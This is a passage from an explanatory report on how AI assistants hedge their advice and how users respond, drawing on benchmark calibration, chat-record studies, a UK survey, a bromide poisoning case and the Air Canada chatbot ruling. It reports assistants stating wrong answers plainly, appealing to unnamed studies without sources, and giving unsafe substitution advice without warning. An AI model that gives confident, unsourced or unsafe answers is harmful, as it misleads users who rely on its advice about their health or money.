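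The benchmark consists of hard questions, so errors are probably rarer in everyday use. It also has no separate category for hedged answers, so some of the wrong answers may have begun with "I think", which would have given the reader some warning.

### What a missing hedge tells the user

If an assistant writes "magnesium helps with night cramps", the person might take the lack of a hedge as a sign of good evidence. How much they can conclude from this depends on when that assistant usually hedges.

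Suppose that half of an assistant's answers are right, that it hedges 10 percent of the right ones, and that every answer is either hedged or plain. The AUC is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers it hedges and the share of right answers it hedges. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC of 0.82 when told to hedge would mean that it hedges 74 percent of its wrong answers, so a plain answer would be right 78 percent of the time (90/(90 + 26)). With its AUC of 0.62 for ordinary questions, a plain answer would be right a little under 60 percent of the time. With GPT-5's AUC of 0.50, plain and hedged answers would both be right half the time.

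Users rarely know these figures, which can change with each new model. Without them, users can't tell whether a missing hedge means that the evidence is good or merely that the assistant words nearly everything plainly. Hedges can also be too common to single out a few doubtful suggestions. In the chat records that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* analyses, 62 percent of responses by Grok, xAI's assistant, contained uncertain wording.

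### How users reply in real conversations

The same study, from November 2026, is the largest examination so far of how people respond to such wording outside experiments. It covers 489,283 pairs, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and the rest from WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their chats with ChatGPT.

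In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, and the user's reply engaged with it. A language model sorted these replies into three groups. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"). Challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. Accepting meant carrying on without visibly doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers and accepted the other 71.3 percent.

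"Accepting" an answer means much less than acting on it. Someone who asked the assistant about magnesium doses would count as accepting its earlier answer, even if they had first checked it in another window, or were only curious and never bought any. The analysis also excludes answers that got no reply, as when a person reads that magnesium might help, closes the app and walks to a pharmacy. Conversations typically have only one to three message pairs, depending on the platform, so the excluded final answers are a large share of the total and may include much of the advice that people used.

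A human reviewer agreed with the model's label for 89 percent of the replies it labelled as checking and 92 percent of those it labelled as challenging. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher than 28.7 percent.

The researchers then compared how users replied to answers with and without particular features. The relative risk ratios in the table show how much more often users checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, when the feature was present.

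| Feature of the answer | Checking relative to accepting | Challenging relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Stated condition or limitation | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The figures for web addresses come from a less detailed analysis, because so few answers contained one.

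If users checked 10 plain answers for every 70 they accepted, a ratio of 1.10 would mean they checked 11 uncertain answers for every 70 they accepted. The difference is tiny, but the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Uncertain wording was also the only feature associated significantly more strongly with checking than with challenging. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, it was associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86).

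These ratios are associations, so they don't show that hedges make people check. An assistant may hedge more when a question is difficult or disputed, and users may check answers to such questions anyway. The researchers adjusted for the topic of the first message, the length of the answer, its position in the conversation and the model, but not for whether the answer was right. For example, users disputed answers containing web addresses nearly twice as often, probably because assistants gave links on contested factual questions, where users were already inclined to argue, rather than because of the links themselves.

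Users and topics also differ a great deal. Among conversations with at least five suitable pairs, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in more than 70 percent of those pairs. A check or challenge in one exchange predicted a rate 25 percentage points higher in the next, but nearly all of that link disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation, because some conversations were more argumentative throughout. The experiments that assigned hedges at random avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of what a hedge causes.

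### Claims of authority without a source

Assistants often mention evidence without linking to it. In the same records, they appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9 percent of answers and included a web address in 1.33 percent. They were hardly more likely to include an address when they made such an appeal than when they did not.

Both percentages need correcting. The program that found appeals to authority was right in about two thirds of the cases that a person reviewed, which would reduce the 31.9 percent figure to about 21 percent. The figure for web addresses is probably too low, because the released records don't always keep the links that users saw. For example, among answers in which Perplexity, an AI search service, seemed to cite something, 40 percent had no source in the records.

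Even after generous corrections, phrases such as "studies suggest" seem far more common than sources the user can open. People who read "studies suggest that magnesium might help" may give more weight to the mention of studies than to the word "might", but the chat records can't show whether they do.

### What people tell surveys

Most people's conversations never enter a public collection, but researchers can survey them about their habits. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a University of Oxford report, uses an online survey of 2,002 UK adults from December 2025. The sample matched the population by age, gender and region.

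People who used AI chatbots at least weekly rated how often they used them for five purposes, from "never" to "very often". One purpose was "personal and emotional support", with the examples of talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions. Twelve percent said they used chatbots for this very often and 19 percent occasionally. Women and younger people were more likely to do so.

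This question is an imprecise measure of advice seeking. Someone could talk about a relationship without wanting a recommendation, and the person with cramps might classify their question as a "factual search", which the survey gave as an example of a practical task. About 91 percent of weekly users reported using chatbots for practical tasks at least occasionally, but that category also included writing text and computer code.

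The sample probably contains too many AI users. Its members came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 93 percent had used an AI chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC in which 58 percent of the UK public had used one and 35 percent did so weekly. In the Oxford sample, 68 percent were weekly users, so those who sought personal support made up about 21 percent of all respondents (0.68 × 0.31). With the Ipsos figure for weekly use, the share would be about 11 percent (0.35 × 0.31). Either share would be millions of people, but a national estimate depends heavily on who answers the survey.

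The questionnaire also asked how much people trusted different sources of information. Each person rated the sources on two of six topics, so about 670 people answered for each topic. On health, 67 percent trusted AI chatbots at least somewhat (18 percent trusted them very much), compared with 97 percent for medical experts, 82 percent for online search, 80 percent for friends and family, and 42 percent for newspapers and television. Weekly users had at least three times the odds of trusting chatbots on every topic. They may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who trust chatbots may use them more.

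The survey did not ask whether people had acted on a suggestion or checked it first. Its trust ratings can't be used to infer this, because trust and reliance are only loosely linked. The closest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's trial, in which three quarters of participants said they had followed their assistant's advice, but the researchers had arranged the conversations and filtered out the most dangerous replies.

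A survey could ask, for example, "The last time a chatbot suggested something for your health, what did you do in the following week?" The answers would show roughly how often people act on such advice in ordinary life. Researchers would learn little about the effect of hedges, because few people will remember weeks later whether the chatbot wrote "helps" or "might help". The answers also couldn't show how many people would have bought the same remedy without asking a chatbot.

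### A man who replaced salt with bromide

Case reports can describe rare events that surveys and trials are too small to catch. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, had hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the upper limit of the normal range is about 7. Bromide was once a common sedative, and too much of it can cause psychosis.

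The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He told the doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. They thought the answer had probably concerned another use, such as cleaning.

The doctors had no access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows how its answer was worded. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a statement that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This shows that the model could produce such an answer, but the man may have received a different one, because a model's answer to the same question can vary with what the user wrote before.

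The blood test is strong evidence that bromide made him ill. The evidence that ChatGPT caused him to take it is weaker, because it depends on his account. He had already decided to give up chloride, and he might have found bromide in a chemistry book or on a website. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT recommended anything. If he asked which substances can replace chloride in a chemical compound, "bromide" could have been a correct answer that became dangerous only when he applied it to food.

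For that reason, the usual kind of hedge might not have protected him. "Bromide might work" expresses doubt about whether the substitution will succeed, but the danger was that it would make him ill. Telling him that bromide is poisonous to eat, or asking what he planned to do with it, would have addressed the danger directly. The case therefore supports considering the harm H as well as the probability p, although one patient can't show how many others would respond to such a warning.

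### An airline's wrong promise

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a civil tribunal in British Columbia issued in February 2024, preserves the wording of a chatbot's advice. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt saved a screenshot, bought full-price tickets and applied within that time. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

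The chatbot's answer contained no hedge, but it linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which gave the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal said customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

This case is better evidence of cause than the bromide case because the statement, the purchase and the later application are all on record, and both sides could contest the claims. Moffatt said that they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and the tribunal accepted this as consistent with Moffatt's efforts to ask about the discount. The tribunal still had to judge what one person would have done without the chatbot, but it had good reasons for its conclusion.

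The case is less informative about speculative advice from language models. The conversation took place the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The airline's policy was also a fact it could have looked up, unlike the effect of magnesium on a particular person. A chatbot that wrote "you may be able to claim the discount later" might have prompted Moffatt to check, but giving the correct policy would have been more useful.

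The source of the answer probably mattered too. A customer has good reason to assume that an airline knows its own rules, while the same answer from a general assistant would deserve less trust.

### From single cases to a rate of harm

Both cases became known because something went wrong and someone wrote about it. People leave no such record if they ignore a suggestion, benefit from it, recover at home after following a bad one, or never connect their illness with the advice. Two cases therefore can't show whether this kind of harm happens to one user in a thousand or one in ten million. Estimating the rate would require several quantities, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

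| Quantity | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask for personal advice | Surveys, such as that by Enock and Margetts | Health questions are mixed with other uses |
| Suggestions that are wrong or unsafe | Benchmarks and expert reviews of trial conversations | Few checks of advice in ordinary chats |
| People who act on a suggestion | Self-reports after the UK trial | No purchase or medical records |
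| People who act because of it | Randomised comparisons, such as the Chinese hospital experiment | None that varied the hedges on people's own problems |
| People it harms | Case reports and legal decisions | No count of everyone who received similar advice |

A small rate of unsafe answers can still matter at the scale of these services. In the UK trial, reviewers judged that 0.09 percent of GPT-4o's replies may have been harmful, or about 900 in every million. The share of recipients who would be harmed can't be inferred from short experiments, in which participants accepted up to half of the wrong suggestions that carried a hedge. Many unsafe replies would concern things the person can't or won't do, and some people who acted on one would come to no harm.

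Hospitals could supply part of the missing evidence. When a patient arrives with an unusual poisoning or has waited dangerously long to seek help, staff could ask whether an AI assistant was involved and, with the patient's consent, save the conversation. These records would show whether the assistant hedged, whether the hedge concerned the right danger, and what the patient had told it. To find out whether hedged advice leads to harm less often than unhedged advice, researchers would also need conversations from people who received similar suggestions and stayed well.
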